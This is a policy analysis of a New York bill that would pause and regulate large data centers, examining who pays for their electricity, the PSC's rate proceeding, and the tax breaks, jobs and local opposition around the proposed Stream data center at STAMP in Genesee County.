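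The bill does not make companies give DEC such figures, but the agency could still learn a good deal from other sources. Utilities meter a data center's electricity, public water systems meter the water they supply, and an inspector can measure noise from a public road. The PSC could help DEC get the utilities' figures. But only the operator knows how hard the servers are working or how much of the electricity goes to cooling, and those figures would help most in predicting what a new data center will use.

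Even complete records from existing sites would be of limited use for forecasting. Most of the large computing facilities that opened in New York in the past decade mine cryptocurrency, and miners can shut down when power is expensive, which many operators of AI data centers cannot or will not do. For the larger projects now in the queue, DEC would need records from other states or the developers' own predictions. It could check those predictions later only if the permits required the companies to report what they actually used.

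## Studies of who pays for data centers' electricity

A new data center can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills, depending on the cost of serving it and how regulators divide that cost.

### How one customer changes other people's bills

A New York electricity bill consists mainly of a supply charge for power bought in NYISO's wholesale markets and a delivery charge for the wires. The PSC decides how much a utility may collect for delivery, including a return on its investment, and how much of that each class of customer pays.

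A data center affects delivery charges first through its connection to the grid. The cost of a substation that serves only the data center is fairly easy to bill to it. The cost of reinforcing distant high-voltage lines is harder to assign, because the same lines serve a whole region and the utility can describe the work as a reliability upgrade. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026), a Columbia University review partly funded by Google.org, cites an analysis of PJM, the grid operator for Pennsylvania and twelve other states. The analysis found that ratepayers in seven of those states paid $4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission projects needed to connect data centers.

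Data centers affect supply charges through the prices of energy and capacity. To supply energy, the grid operator calls on the cheapest power plants first and pays all of them the price of the last one it needs. If a data center makes a more expensive plant necessary, everyone pays more, even for power they were already using. Capacity is a payment to plant owners for promising to be available, and its price rises when expected peak demand gets close to the supply on offer.

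Extra electricity sales can also lower bills. A utility spends much the same on poles and storm repairs however much electricity it delivers, so a customer that pays more than the cost of serving it reduces what other customers need to pay. Their bills fall only if regulators pass that gain on. Burgess (2026), in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, warns that some utilities combine updated costs with older, lower sales figures when they propose new rates, which keeps rates high.

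### An illustrative example

The figures in this example are invented. A utility spends $800 million a year on its grid and delivers 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so customers pay 8 cents per kilowatt-hour for delivery. A household using 600 kilowatt-hours a month pays $576 a year. A new data center will use 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, a steady draw of about 114 MW, and the equipment to serve it adds $120 million a year to the utility's costs.

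| How the utility recovers the cost | Data center pays | Other customers pay | Change in the household's yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center pays all its new costs and $20 million toward the existing grid | $140 million | $780 million | −$14 |
| Everyone pays the same rate | $84 million | $836 million | +$26 |
| Data center gets a discounted rate of 4 cents | $40 million | $880 million | +$58 |
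| Utility builds the equipment but the data center never opens | Nothing | $920 million | +$86 |

Charging everyone the same rate raises the household's bill because the new equipment costs 12 cents for each kilowatt-hour the data center uses, while the old grid costs 8 cents. If the new equipment had cost less than 8 cents, the same rule would have lowered the bill.

If the data center also raises the wholesale price by 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, the household's supply charge goes up by about $22 a year. This turns a saving of $14 into a loss of $7, even though the data center has paid all its grid costs. Separate delivery rates can't prevent this, so the bill has a second mechanism for wholesale prices.

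### Retail prices across the country

Some of the best evidence that growth in electricity use can lower prices comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, by Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, examines what drove prices in each state. From 2019 to 2024, inflation-adjusted prices fell in the states where electricity use grew most and generally rose where it shrank, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of the laboratory's work. The pattern held in a regression, which separates the effect of growth from that of other factors.

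Rivera Rivota and colleagues' explanation is that utilities in those years spent mostly on replacing old equipment, which they would have had to do anyway, so extra sales helped to pay for it. This explanation may not hold for a boom that needs new lines and power plants.

There are other reasons for caution. A state's average price combines all customers, but household rates rose 27 percent between 2019 and 2024, while commercial and industrial rates rose 19 percent. Companies like to build where power is cheap, so low prices may be partly a cause of growth. The data end in 2024, before PJM's capacity prices jumped. The laboratory's results also differed in the PJM region, according to E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026).

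Two studies of smaller areas, however, link data centers to higher prices. E3 describes a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average increase in retail rates in a group of US counties after their first data center arrived. Another study, which Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite, compared wholesale prices near data centers with prices more than 150 miles away and linked proximity to increases of up to 20 percent. Data centers tend to cluster where the grid is already busy, which could account for some of that difference.

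The review also covers a study of hyperscale data centers in California, Oregon, Virginia and Mississippi, which found that they paid at least what they cost to serve. A typical 100 MW site paid about $3.4 million more than it cost to serve in 2025, and the study projects that this surplus will reach $6.1 million by 2030. Spread across a million households, the 2025 surplus is $3.40 each for the year. A small rise in wholesale prices would cancel that benefit.

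### Capacity prices in PJM

Data centers have had a much larger effect on PJM's capacity auctions. The price of one megawatt of capacity rose from $28.92 a day for the year beginning in June 2024 to $269.92 a day for the next year, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026). In the three auctions since then, it has been between $325 and $334.

PJM's independent market monitor estimates data centers' share of auction costs by comparing each auction's cost with what it would have been without them. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centers, and $29.4 billion, or 46 percent, of the total cost of the last four auctions.

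In the first half of 2026, this added $11.11 to the wholesale cost of a megawatt-hour of power, raising it from $103.40 to $114.50 (nearly 11 percent). A household using 600 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $6.70 more each month if utilities passed the cost on evenly. The true effect is probably larger, because the estimate leaves out any increase in energy and transmission prices (Utility Dive, 2026).

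But data centers did not cause all of PJM's recent price increases. Wholesale power cost $38 more per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and energy prices accounted for about $23 of that. Monitoring Analytics does not estimate how much of the $23 came from data centers.

Much of the capacity cost comes from data centers that do not exist yet, because PJM buys capacity well in advance, using a forecast of demand. In the December 2025 auction, for the year beginning in June 2027, unbuilt data centers accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to the industry, Utility Dive reported. Households will pay for that capacity even if some of the projects never open.

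New Jersey's investigators found that obstacles outside the market are delaying power plant construction, even though high prices should encourage companies to build. Investors are also wary because they can't predict how much data centers will grow or how PJM will change its rules.

In the Rutgers University study *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?*, Tuvel (2026) answers "mostly not yet". That is hard to reconcile with the monitor's figures, since New Jersey's utilities pay PJM's capacity prices. The answer may depend on whether one counts only local costs or also the effect of data centers in Virginia and other PJM states.

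### Why New York may be different

New York holds its capacity auctions shortly before the months they cover. Data centers that are only forecast to open in two years should therefore affect current bills much less than they do in PJM. Those that open could still raise capacity prices, particularly because the state has so little spare capacity. New York City and Long Island have their own capacity requirements, so a data center near Buffalo should affect prices in those two areas less than it does upstate.

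The possible benefits are also smaller in New York. Its utilities sold most of their power plants when the state opened generation to competition in the late 1990s, so a new customer mainly helps to pay for power lines. Utilities in Virginia and Mississippi still own plants, and a new customer there can help to pay for those too.

*Making Energy More Affordable in New York* (2026) estimates how much new data centers would cost the state's households. Knight, Kwok and colleagues at the consulting firm Synapse Energy Economics wrote it for two environmental groups, NRDC and Evergreen Collaborative. They used the past relationship between demand and energy prices to model every hour of 2030 with and without new data centers, and repeated this for more than 20 years of weather. In their model, the data centers would cost each household $126 a year downstate and $217 upstate, where households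 use more electricity.

The study's method is reasonable, but its forecast that data centers will add 27 TWh to annual demand by 2030 is high. In the NYISO figures that Modo Energy reported, all large customers, including factories, would add only 11.4 TWh by then. If the price effect shrank in proportion, it would be about $53 downstate and $92 upstate. It might well shrink further, because prices tend to rise faster as supply tightens.

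The study also assumes that few new power plants open. It leaves out capacity prices and new transmission lines, which would add to bills, and the sharing of existing grid costs, which would reduce them. So even with a better forecast, it would not show the full effect on a household's bill.

Knight and colleagues expect few data centers to open before 2030, so a one-year pause would mostly postpone these costs. They say that requiring data centers to bring enough new clean power to cover all their added demand would save the same amounts. The bill would require only a third of a data center's electricity to be renewable in 2030, and the text printed by the New York State Senate does not require that power to come from new plants. A data center could comply by buying power from an existing wind farm, which would add nothing to the state's supply.

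### What had already raised New York's bills

City Journal says state policymakers, not data centers, "played a significant role" in New York's price increases. Data centers probably did have little to do with the increases, since few large ones opened in the state in the past decade.

It is harder to prove that state policy raised rates. Knight and colleagues studied seven utilities that make 97 percent of residential sales. They found that transmission and distribution accounted for 56 percent of the average increase in residential rates from 2017 to 2025, and supply for 39 percent. Nearly half of New York's electricity comes from gas, and the price of electricity closely follows the price of gas, which the state government does not control.

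These categories do not separate policy from other causes. Delivery costs include both new lines for renewable power and replacements for worn-out equipment, which any state would have to buy. Supply costs depend on both the gas market and how many plants the state has allowed to open or forced to close. The breakdown therefore shows that delivery costs mattered more than supply costs, but not how much the Legislature or state regulators contributed to either.

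City Journal also says the 2019 climate law accounts for 5 to 10 percent of monthly bills, but it gives no source. Even if the range is correct, it is a share of the whole bill, and the law's share of the increase could be larger. For example, if a bill rose from $100 to $140 after the law passed, charges worth 5 to 10 percent of the new bill would be $7 to $14, or about 18 to 35 percent of the increase. On those assumptions, the law would be an important cause of the increase, but other causes would account for most of it.

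Earthjustice, which supports the pause, says New Yorkers are already paying "triple for energy from previous years", but it doesn't name a year or cite a source. Any increase that came before the data center boom is weak evidence against data centers, although it leaves households less able to afford another increase.

### Whether new customers already pay for their connections

City Journal's third claim is that New York already has a "beneficiary pays" rule for connecting large customers. The New York Public Service Commission's *Order Instituting Proceeding and Soliciting Comments* (2026) confirms this. State regulations require customers to pay installation costs for new facilities, including upgrades the utility identifies while studying their connection. A utility must serve a building within 100 feet of its lines, and the commission may make more distant customers pay for the extra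 equipment.

But the rule applies to upgrades that "directly benefit" the new customer. It is much less useful for a distant transmission line with many users, and it does not cover higher wholesale prices. The PSC itself concluded that it needed to make sure the rule kept protecting other customers from the cost of connecting data centers and supplying them with enough electricity. The rule exists, as City Journal says, but it does not make new protections unnecessary.

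### The PSC's proceeding and the bill's rate classes

The PSC opened its proceeding on large customers on February 12, 2026, four months before the Legislature passed the bill. Its aims include making data centers bear the costs they impose and finding ways for large customers to lower rates for everyone. The PSC said it might require long-term contracts, on-site generation or storage, or reduced use when power is short, or might change the rules for sharing costs.

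| | PSC proceeding | The bill |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rates for data centers | Possible | Required at 20 MW or more |
| Grid costs of serving them | PSC is considering how to divide them | Data centers as a class pay all of them |
| Wholesale price increases they cause | PSC asked for ideas | Data centers pay, through a charge updated every year |
| Deadline | Staff proposals due by February 12, 2027; none for a decision | Fully in place by June 1, 2030 |

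The PSC's staff held a technical conference on October 28. Earthjustice asked for another on November 16, complaining that the first had dealt mainly with fossil fuels, according to readMedia's *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026). The staff will next write a paper with recommendations, and the public can comment on it before the PSC decides anything. The PSC's secretary can extend the deadlines for these steps. *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026) reports that on September 17 the PSC also proposed an outline for an environmental review, which will examine the effects on electricity customers.

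So far, the proceeding has produced questions but no new rates. The PSC does not need the bill to create a class for data centers, because existing law lets utilities propose such classes and the PSC approve them. The bill would mainly take away the PSC's choice about whether to create one. The PSC could finish well before 2030 or decide that existing rates need only small changes.

The Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill before Congress that the House passed in September, would only have states consider making large customers responsible for increased costs, according to NPR's *AI data centers* (2026).

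New York's bill would make data centers pay the costs of serving them but leaves the PSC to decide how much of the existing grid those costs include. In the illustrative example, the household saves money only because the data center contributes $20 million to the existing grid. If the PSC counted only new equipment, households would avoid an increase in their electricity costs but would not get a reduction.

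A separate class also protects other customers only while it has members who can pay. Some utilities may have only one large data center, and if it closed, no one would be left in the class to pay for its substation. The bill allows but does not require a financial guarantee against this, so the PSC's power to require long contracts could matter as much as the class itself.

### Whether anyone can calculate the price increases

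The bill would make large data centers pay for all increases in commodity prices "attributable to" them after it takes effect. New York has worked out how to assign such costs before, in a simple case. Some upstate towns run their own utilities and receive a fixed amount of cheap hydropower. When cryptocurrency miners moved in, the towns had to buy more expensive power and charge everyone for it. In 2018 the PSC let them set special rates that protected other customers from that cost. The calculation was manageable because each town knew how much extra power it bought and what it paid.

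No record shows how much data centers change prices across a statewide market, so the PSC and NYISO would have to estimate what prices would have been without large data centers, as Monitoring Analytics does for capacity and Knight and colleagues do for energy. An estimate for one capacity auction is fairly straightforward, because the operator knows what each plant offered and can rerun the auction with less demand.

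Estimating the costs that data centers add gets harder over several years, because companies would have built or closed different power plants without them. RTO Insider quotes Monitoring Analytics as saying that PJM might eventually have run short of spare supply even without data centers, but slowly enough for the market to respond. A charge that ignored this would gradually become too high. It could also leave out some costs if investors delayed building power plants because they did not know how many data centers would come.

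Another difficulty is dividing an increase that has several causes. Suppose power costs $50 per megawatt-hour without new customers, $55 with either a group of data centers or a chip factory, and $70 with both. Once both are connected, removing either one lowers the price by $15. If each paid for the difference it made, together they would pay for a $30 increase, although the price rose by only $20. The PSC could split the $20 equally, but the data centers' lawyers could dispute that judgment about fairness.

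The charge could also be large. If data centers using 10 TWh a year raised the wholesale price by $2 per megawatt-hour, other customers using 150 TWh would pay an extra $300 million. To cover that, the data centers would have to pay an extra $30 per megawatt-hour. Small errors in the estimated price increase would therefore make a big difference to their bills. Existing large data centers would be in the same class, so they could pay for increases that new ones caused.

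The bill requires data centers to bear "all costs" attributable to them. No method can determine those costs exactly, but the PSC can produce a defensible estimate. A chapter amendment could reduce disputes by naming a method or by telling the PSC to use a reasonable estimate.

The US Department of Energy argued in a federal filing that continuously tracking whether projects open, shrink or get canceled could help assign the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). New York could use records like these to avoid blaming data centers that never opened.

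The state could also make the calculation less important by getting data centers to use less power at peak times. NYISO's modeling suggests that this could considerably shrink the state's projected shortage, according to *When data centers use power could shape New York's grid shortfall* (2026). Monitoring Analytics proposes going further by making data centers buy their capacity in a separate auction, so that their demand doesn't raise the price for anyone else. The PSC could not do this alone, because federal regulators must approve changes to NYISO's market rules.

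## Jobs, tax revenue and subsidies

Several of the bill's main opponents accept that data centers should pay for the power they use. But they argue that New York would lose construction work, tax revenue and future investment if it stopped issuing permits for a year.

### Opposition to the whole bill and opposition to the freeze

The Business Council of New York State, a business lobby, rejects the freeze and most of the permanent rules in its memo on the passed bill, *S.10642 (Gonzalez)/A .11560 (Rules/Barrett)*. It expects the PSC to adopt some of the same protections anyway, including financial guarantees and community benefits. It objects that New York has never before imposed public-works wages on private projects that get no state or local aid. Like City Journal, it complains that the renewable-power rules leave out nuclear plants, and it adds that solar panels to power a 20 MW data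 center could cover more than 500 acres. The acreage is about right, but the bill would not require panels where they are infeasible.

The Business Council's best point is that the bill requires DEC to add up the subsidies that data centers receive but not the jobs they create or the taxes they pay. Legislators could not judge from a report limited to those topics whether a subsidy was worth its cost. The group also calls the pause "delay for the sake of delay" because the report may arrive after the pause has ended. It incorrectly claims that the pause covers approvals from every state agency.

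The memo ends by opposing S9144-A/A10141-A, which is the number of the earlier moratorium bill. Much of its closing text comes from a joint memo against that bill, signed by 21 organizations and published by the Capital Region Chamber. The signers include the Data Center Coalition and the Long Island Association, a regional business group. The joint memo opposes a freeze of more than three years, so it is weak evidence of what each signer thinks of a one-year freeze. The Data Center Coalition has made its view clear elsewhere. Its state policy director, Khara Boender, said a statewide moratorium would signal that New York was "closed for business", according to Inside Climate News.

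Some signers, including the utility National Grid and the power plant owner Constellation, would profit from higher electricity demand. The joint memo also cites data centers' efficiency, reporting that their electricity use rose only 6 percent from 2010 to 2018 while their computing output rose 550 percent. Those years came before the AI boom, and the forecasts for New York now show much faster growth in electricity use.

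The unions object mainly to the bill's one-year freeze. In *Opposition to Proposed Data Center Moratorium Legislation*, Local 43 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), which represents electrical workers in central New York, opposes the passed bill and three others. But its business manager, Alan Marzullo, wants data centers to pay for their grid connections, provide financial guarantees, pay prevailing wages and fund community benefits, and the bill's permanent rules would require much of this. Removing the freeze would meet most of his objections, though he might still dispute how the bill spends the community money. Ed Nadeau of the Pipe Trades objects only to the freeze. He told Inside Climate News that his members had trained for years to build and maintain data centers.

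Local 43 also opposes other bills, including S9182/A10852, which would end public subsidies for data centers. The omnibus leaves those subsidies in place. Marzullo would keep them and attach labor standards.

The Genesee County Economic Development Center (GCEDC), a public agency that recruits companies and can exempt them from taxes, has a particular project to protect. Its president, Mark Masse, called the bill an "egregious infringement on our local decision-making rights" (Rivers, 2026, *State Legislature expected to pass moratorium on new data centers*). Masse said the legislation required new environmental regulations. The February version did, but the June bill requires the Department of Environmental Conservation only to recommend them.

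Other businesses disagree about a pause. The American Fintech Council's *AFC Veto Request for S10642/A11560 to Governor Hochul* (2026) asks for a veto of the entire bill on behalf of financial technology companies. Nearly 500 small business owners signed a letter supporting the three-year version, according to Food & Water Watch's *Nearly 500 NY Small Businesses Back Statewide Moratorium on AI Data Centers* (2026). It quotes Finger Lakes winemakers, among others, who worry about their water and electricity bills. Neither side surveyed businesses in general.

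### The proposed data center at STAMP

Opponents' main example is a data center that Dallas-based Stream US Data Centers wants to build in the Town of Alabama, between Buffalo and Rochester. It would be in the Science, Technology and Advanced Manufacturing Park (STAMP), a 1,250-acre industrial park. The Genesee County Economic Development Center (GCEDC) had trouble filling the park despite about 15 years of planning and $100 million in state grants, according to Investigative Post's *STAMP data center could jack up power bills* (2025).

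The project has grown a great deal since GCEDC first approved it.

| Version | Cost | Power | Permanent jobs | Tax breaks sought | Tax breaks per permanent job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $6.3 billion | 250 MW | 122 | $472 million | $3.9 million |
| February 2026 | Over $11 billion | 500 MW | 125 | $744 million | $6.0 million |
| March 2026 | $19.4 billion | 500 MW | 125 | $1,463 million | $11.7 million |

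Between the first and last versions of Stream's data center proposal, the cost tripled, the power doubled and the number of promised jobs rose by three. The last increase in cost was probably for equipment, because the planned floor area and power did not change between February and March. The tax breaks Stream wants also suggest this. It is seeking an exemption of $715.9 million from the state's sales tax and the same amount from the local sales tax. At the state's rate of 4 percent, the state exemption corresponds to $17.9 billion of purchases, or 92 percent of the project's cost.

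The project has also moved more slowly than its promoters expected. The Tonawanda Seneca Nation, whose reservation borders the park, joined the Sierra Club in suing GCEDC in July 2025, and GCEDC withdrew its approvals that September. The Nation describes these events in a statement published in Global Justice Ecology Project's *Stop the STAMP Data Center on Seneca Land* (2026). Stream then submitted the larger plan, and in February 2026 it hoped to start building that year, open in 2027 and finish in 2030 (Rivers, *Stream Data Center at STAMP offers 'generational revenue' for Genesee County*, 2026).

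On June 3, Masse was still saying construction could start within weeks. A month later, the agency told the town that it could not finish its environmental paperwork in time for a planning board meeting on July 6. The town's supervisor explained in *Planning Board Meeting Update* (Crossen, 2026) that the board could not act without the paperwork. This delay came before Hochul's July 14 order, which now holds up the project's state permits. On November 11, the Nation said that local officials had still not voted to approve the project.

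### How the promised revenue adds up

GCEDC says the data center would bring in about $700 million over 30 years. *Hearing on incentives for massive data center at STAMP shows strong opposition* (Rivers, 2026) lists the payments that make up that total. The largest is a payment in lieu of taxes (PILOT), which a developer makes under an agreement instead of paying ordinary property tax.

| Payment | Who receives it | Amount | Over 30 years |
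|---|---|---|---|
| PILOT and host payments | County, town and school district | $7 million a year, rising 2 percent annually | $283.9 million |
| Zoning agreement | Town | One payment | $1.9 million |
| Sales tax on electricity | County | $9 million a year | $270 million |
| Fire district fees | Fire district | $170,579 a year | $5.1 million |
| Project fee | GCEDC | 0.75 percent of the project's cost | $146 million |
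| Total | | | $707 million |

About a fifth of the total would go to GCEDC itself. Masse says the fee would help pay for public water and for work at the agency's other business parks. Christian Yunker, who chairs the county legislature, put the cost of the water improvements the county needs at $500 million to $600 million, according to Finger Lakes Public Radio (2026). But GCEDC also leads the environmental review. The Investigative Post column *Data center deal wrong on so many levels* (2026) calls this a "huge conflict of interest", because the agency earns the fee only if the project goes ahead. The criticism is fair even if everyone at the agency is honest. Stream's opponents had asked for DEC to lead the review instead.

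A smaller figure, close to $500 million in lost revenue over 30 years, also appears in the debate, but it has no clear source. It does not match GCEDC's list, which totals $561 million without the agency's fee and $286 million for the PILOT, host and zoning payments alone. It may be a rough version of the $561 million or come from an earlier draft of the deal. The area would lose 30 years of revenue if Stream canceled the project, but not if the project started a year late.

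None of these totals subtracts the tax breaks. The local share of the exemptions, including mortgage tax, is $732 million, more than the $561 million that local governments would receive. The Rochester area's transit authority, for example, would forgo $6.2 million, according to Barnhart in *Let's Talk About STAMP*. Local governments would lose the $732 million only if Stream would have built at STAMP without the exemptions, because they would never have collected that money if it had gone elsewhere.

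The PILOT is small compared with the $19.4 billion investment, but most of that investment is business equipment, which New York does not tax as property. Some Virginia counties do. AI Now Institute's *Economic Development* reports that Henrico County raised its tax on data center equipment in 2025 from $0.40 to $2.60 per $100 of assessed value. A New York town is therefore unlikely to get as much revenue as these counties do from a similar building. The sales tax that Stream wants to avoid is New York's main way to tax the servers.

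### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

GCEDC expects the project to employ 1,200 construction workers for five years and pay them a total of $505 million, or about $84,000 a year each if all of them work the full five years. Greater Rochester Enterprise's *A $19.4 Billion Opportunity for Genesee County and Greater Rochester, NY* puts the number of construction jobs at more than 6,000. Both figures probably describe the same work, with the larger one counting job-years (one job for one year) rather than workers, since 1,200 people working for five years make 6,000 job-years.

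Even so, construction would provide more work than the finished data center, where the 125 permanent employees would work 3,750 job-years over three decades. This supports the construction unions' claim that critics overlook most of the jobs. Marzullo adds that data centers create work on substations and transmission lines, and Stream has promised to spend $268 million on electrical infrastructure at STAMP. The permanent employees would earn an average of $88,000 a year, according to Barnhart, or about $11 million in total.

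The subsidy per job depends heavily on whether the construction work counts:

- Dividing the $1,463 million in tax breaks by 125 permanent jobs gives $11.7 million each, the figure that Investigative Post calculated and that opponents of the project cite.
- Dividing it by all 9,750 job-years, in construction and operation, gives about $150,000 for each year of work.

The second figure is fairer to the project but is still far more than the average salary. Neither figure includes a $56 million state grant for a substation at STAMP, most of which would serve only the data center, according to NY Renews' *Public Comments on STREAM US Data Centers STAMP Data Center Complex*. NY Renews is part of the campaign against the project. Counting the whole grant would raise the subsidy to $12.2 million per permanent job.

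Other data centers in New York show that the number of workers depends little on the size of the investment. A proposed $1.5 billion data center in Niagara Falls would employ about 1,000 construction workers, according to *Path Clearer for NFR Data Center* (Farina, 2026). The STAMP project would cost thirteen times as much but employ only a fifth more. In Orangeburg, near the New Jersey border, a county agency gave a JP Morgan data center $77 million in subsidies for a single permanent job, according to *Support for Bill Banning Data Center Subsidies* by the watchdog group Reinvent Albany.

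Subsidy per job is a poor measure of whether a data center is worth having, because one with few workers could still benefit its community if it paid a lot of tax and did little harm. But an agency that justifies a subsidy by the jobs it creates should expect people to calculate the subsidy per job.

### What else could use the site

On jobs, Garofalo and Adelson reply that a town can look for something better than a data center, a claim that is easier to test at STAMP than in most places. Stream would occupy 90 of the park's 1,250 acres, which its development manager, Bradley Wells, cited as evidence that it would use the land efficiently. But it would use about 80 percent of the park's power, Barnhart writes. That would leave other companies plenty of land but only about 125 MW.

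In March 2025, Masse said the agency had chosen Stream over two other data center proposals partly because Stream's project would leave room for manufacturers, according to Video News Service's *GENESEE COUNTY/GCEDC Board approves $6.3 billion Data Center in Alabama* (2025). The project he described needed half as much power as the current one.

STAMP has had mixed success in attracting manufacturers. In 2021 GCEDC approved subsidies worth $4 million per job for the hydrogen company Plug Power, according to Reinvent Albany's *Subsidy Sheet* (2025). Plug Power never opened a plant there and is now selling its land to Stream. Edwards Vacuum, the park's first operating tenant, opened a $319 million plant in October 2026, according to Fanelli's *Edwards Vacuum opens $319 million plant at Genesee County's STAMP* (2026). The Edwards plant shows that the park can attract other industry, but it has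 attracted very little in 15 years. If GCEDC turned Stream away, much of the site could stay empty for a long time.

### Objections from the Tonawanda Seneca Nation and environmental groups

No amount of revenue would resolve the Tonawanda Seneca Nation's objection. Its Council of Chiefs says that building STAMP violates the 1794 Treaty of Canandaigua, which guarantees the Haudenosaunee Confederacy, which includes the Seneca, the "free use and enjoyment" of their lands. The Nation hunts and gathers medicinal plants in the Big Woods beside the park. It wants Governor Hochul to stop the data center permanently, and a one-year pause would only delay it.

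Noise is a major concern. Wells told reporters that the data center would produce 65 decibels by day and 45 at night at its property line, and likened the nighttime level to a quiet office. At the March hearing, Scott Logan, a chief of the Nation's Bear Clan, said nobody knew what the noise would do to deer and plants. Meeting noise limits written for people would not show how the noise affects them. Masse said in June that the project would meet local noise limits, although up to three noise studies were still under way.

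Kacey Stewart, an environmental researcher from nearby Elba, told the hearing that the project would break up the land between four wildlife management areas and make it harder for animals to move. The Iroquois National Wildlife Refuge attracts 80,000 visitors a year, and fishing brings Orleans County $28 million. Speakers feared that wastewater would harm Oak Orchard Creek, where many of the anglers go. The $28 million covers all the county's fishing and is not an estimate of the damage, but GCEDC's revenue total does not subtract anything for possible losses in fishing or tourism.

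Diane Ciurczak of the Sierra Club's Niagara Group wanted a full environmental impact study before GCEDC approved any incentives. She also worried about diesel generators and nearly 200 rooftop chillers. Masse later said each building would have one propane generator and a closed cooling system that would use very little water. One generator could not run a building that draws about 167 MW, so it would presumably supply only essential equipment.

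Masse also said, too confidently, that it had "already been established" that the project would not affect residential electricity bills. Stream has agreed not to seek cheap hydropower or discounted rates and may well pay for its own connection. But another 500 MW of demand would probably raise wholesale prices, particularly when NYISO's summer margin for the whole state is only 417 MW.

More than 300 people came to the hearing, and nearly all the speakers opposed the project. Carpenters' and laborers' unions supported it. The hearing shows that the town's decision would be contested even without state action, although it does not measure opinion in the county, because public hearings attract people with strong feelings.

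### The cost of a delay and the cost of a cancellation

The revenue at stake depends mostly on whether a pause would postpone the STAMP project or end it. If the project were only delayed by a year, local governments would still receive 30 years of payments but would lose the use of the money for a year. The table shows the value of that loss at a 4 percent interest rate, assuming GCEDC's promised payments are accurate.

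| | One-year delay | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to local governments | $561 million arrives a year late | $561 million lost |
| The same loss in today's money | About $12 million | About $315 million |
| Construction pay | $505 million arrives a year late | $505 million lost |
| Permanent jobs | 125 start a year late | 125 lost |

On these figures, canceling a project would cost local governments about 26 times as much as delaying it by a year. A 4 percent chance of cancellation would therefore have about the same expected cost as a certain one-year delay.

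A one-year delay would be more serious for construction workers than the table suggests. The project would pay them about $101 million a year, and an electrician who needs work in 2027 cannot pay that year's rent with wages from 2028. Other projects might employ some of them. Gonzalez says housing and the bill's grid improvements will provide work for the building trades, but she has not said how much or when.

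Opponents have reason to think delayed projects could end up canceled. The Lexington Institute's *Gov. Hochul's Data Center Moratorium Veto Deliberations* argues that companies are making major decisions about AI now, so a year's pause would put New York "at the back of the line". The Citizens Research Council of Michigan, writing about local moratoriums there, argues more cautiously that proposals may become rare once the grid runs out of room for new data centers, and that towns that discouraged them may regret losing the tax base. By that reasoning, a pause would be most costly if it covered the last year of a boom.

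Stream has not abandoned its project so far. *Plug Power announces land sale to Stream Data Centers* (Ashley, 2026) reports that in mid-July Plug Power's chief executive said the company's $142 million land sale to Stream would go ahead, with a final deadline in March. The chief executive has an interest in sounding confident, and the sale could still collapse. But a developer that expected a pause to ruin its project would have little reason to buy the land.

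The bill might also add less than a year to the wait at STAMP. The July order already stops the project's permits until the state finishes its environmental study (Foley & Lardner, *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, 2026). If the study took a year and Hochul signed the bill in mid-December, the bill would add about five months. It would add the whole year for data centers from 20 MW up to 50 MW, which the order doesn't cover.

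A delay could even benefit taxpayers if it gave the state time to repeal sales tax exemptions. Hochul wants the Legislature to repeal them for very large data centers, according to Orleans Hub's *NY puts one-year moratorium on large-scale data centers* (2026). GCEDC has not yet granted Stream's exemptions, so a repeal might take effect before it does. If Stream still built the project, local governments would gain up to $716 million in sales tax, far more than a year's delay would cost them. But the repeal would require a separate law, because the moratorium bill does not change the exemptions.

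### Why promises, audits and models disagree

Promoters' totals describe what a data center would pay. Audits measure what a state gets in return for its tax breaks, and economic models estimate how spending spreads through a region. These methods can produce very different results for the same project because each uses a different assumption about what would happen without the project.

| Estimate | What it counts | Assumption about what happens without the project |
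|---|---|---|
| Promoters' totals | Payments by the developer, before subtracting tax breaks | The site produces no other revenue |
| Audits of tax breaks | New tax revenue compared with the tax given up | Some companies would have come anyway |
| Economic models | Direct jobs, plus jobs at suppliers and in local shops | Workers and suppliers would not be busy elsewhere |

The AI Now Institute reports that the few states that have calculated their returns lose between 52 and 70 cents for each dollar of sales tax exemptions for data centers. The institute campaigns against these subsidies, and its summary does not name the states or explain their methods. These states may also not be typical of the rest. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks corporate subsidies and that the institute cites, wants states to exclude data centers from such exemptions.

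The STAMP figures give a similar result for New York State. The state would give up $732 million in sales and mortgage tax and collect about $270 million in sales tax on the data center's electricity over 30 years. If it also collected 5 percent of construction and permanent workers' pay in income tax, that would add about $42 million. The state would then recover 43 cents of each dollar given up, a loss of 57 cents. This rough calculation leaves out business taxes and any work the project creates elsewhere.

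Even with a loss of 57 cents on the dollar, the state could be richer with the data center than without it. If Stream would build in another state without the exemption, New York would never receive the $732 million, and the $312 million would be a gain. If Stream would build at STAMP anyway, the state would lose the full $732 million and gain nothing from the exemption. Auditors have to estimate how many companies would build in New York without the exemption, and a small change in that estimate can turn a loss into a gain.

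For local governments, too, the result depends on whether the exemption brings Stream to STAMP. They would gain $561 million if it does and lose $732 million if Stream would have come anyway. They would come out ahead on average only if the exemption had at least a 57 percent chance of changing Stream's decision. Counting interest at 4 percent raises that threshold to about two-thirds, because they would give up most of the sales tax during construction but receive the payments over 30 years.

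Nobody outside the company knows how likely that is. Wells said that STAMP attracted Stream because it already had electricity, water and sewers, which few sites can offer. That suggests the company might come without the full exemption. But other states exempt data centers from sales tax, so Stream could save a great deal by building in one of them. A company has a financial incentive to say that it needs the subsidy, and a development agency that earns a fee has little reason to question that claim.

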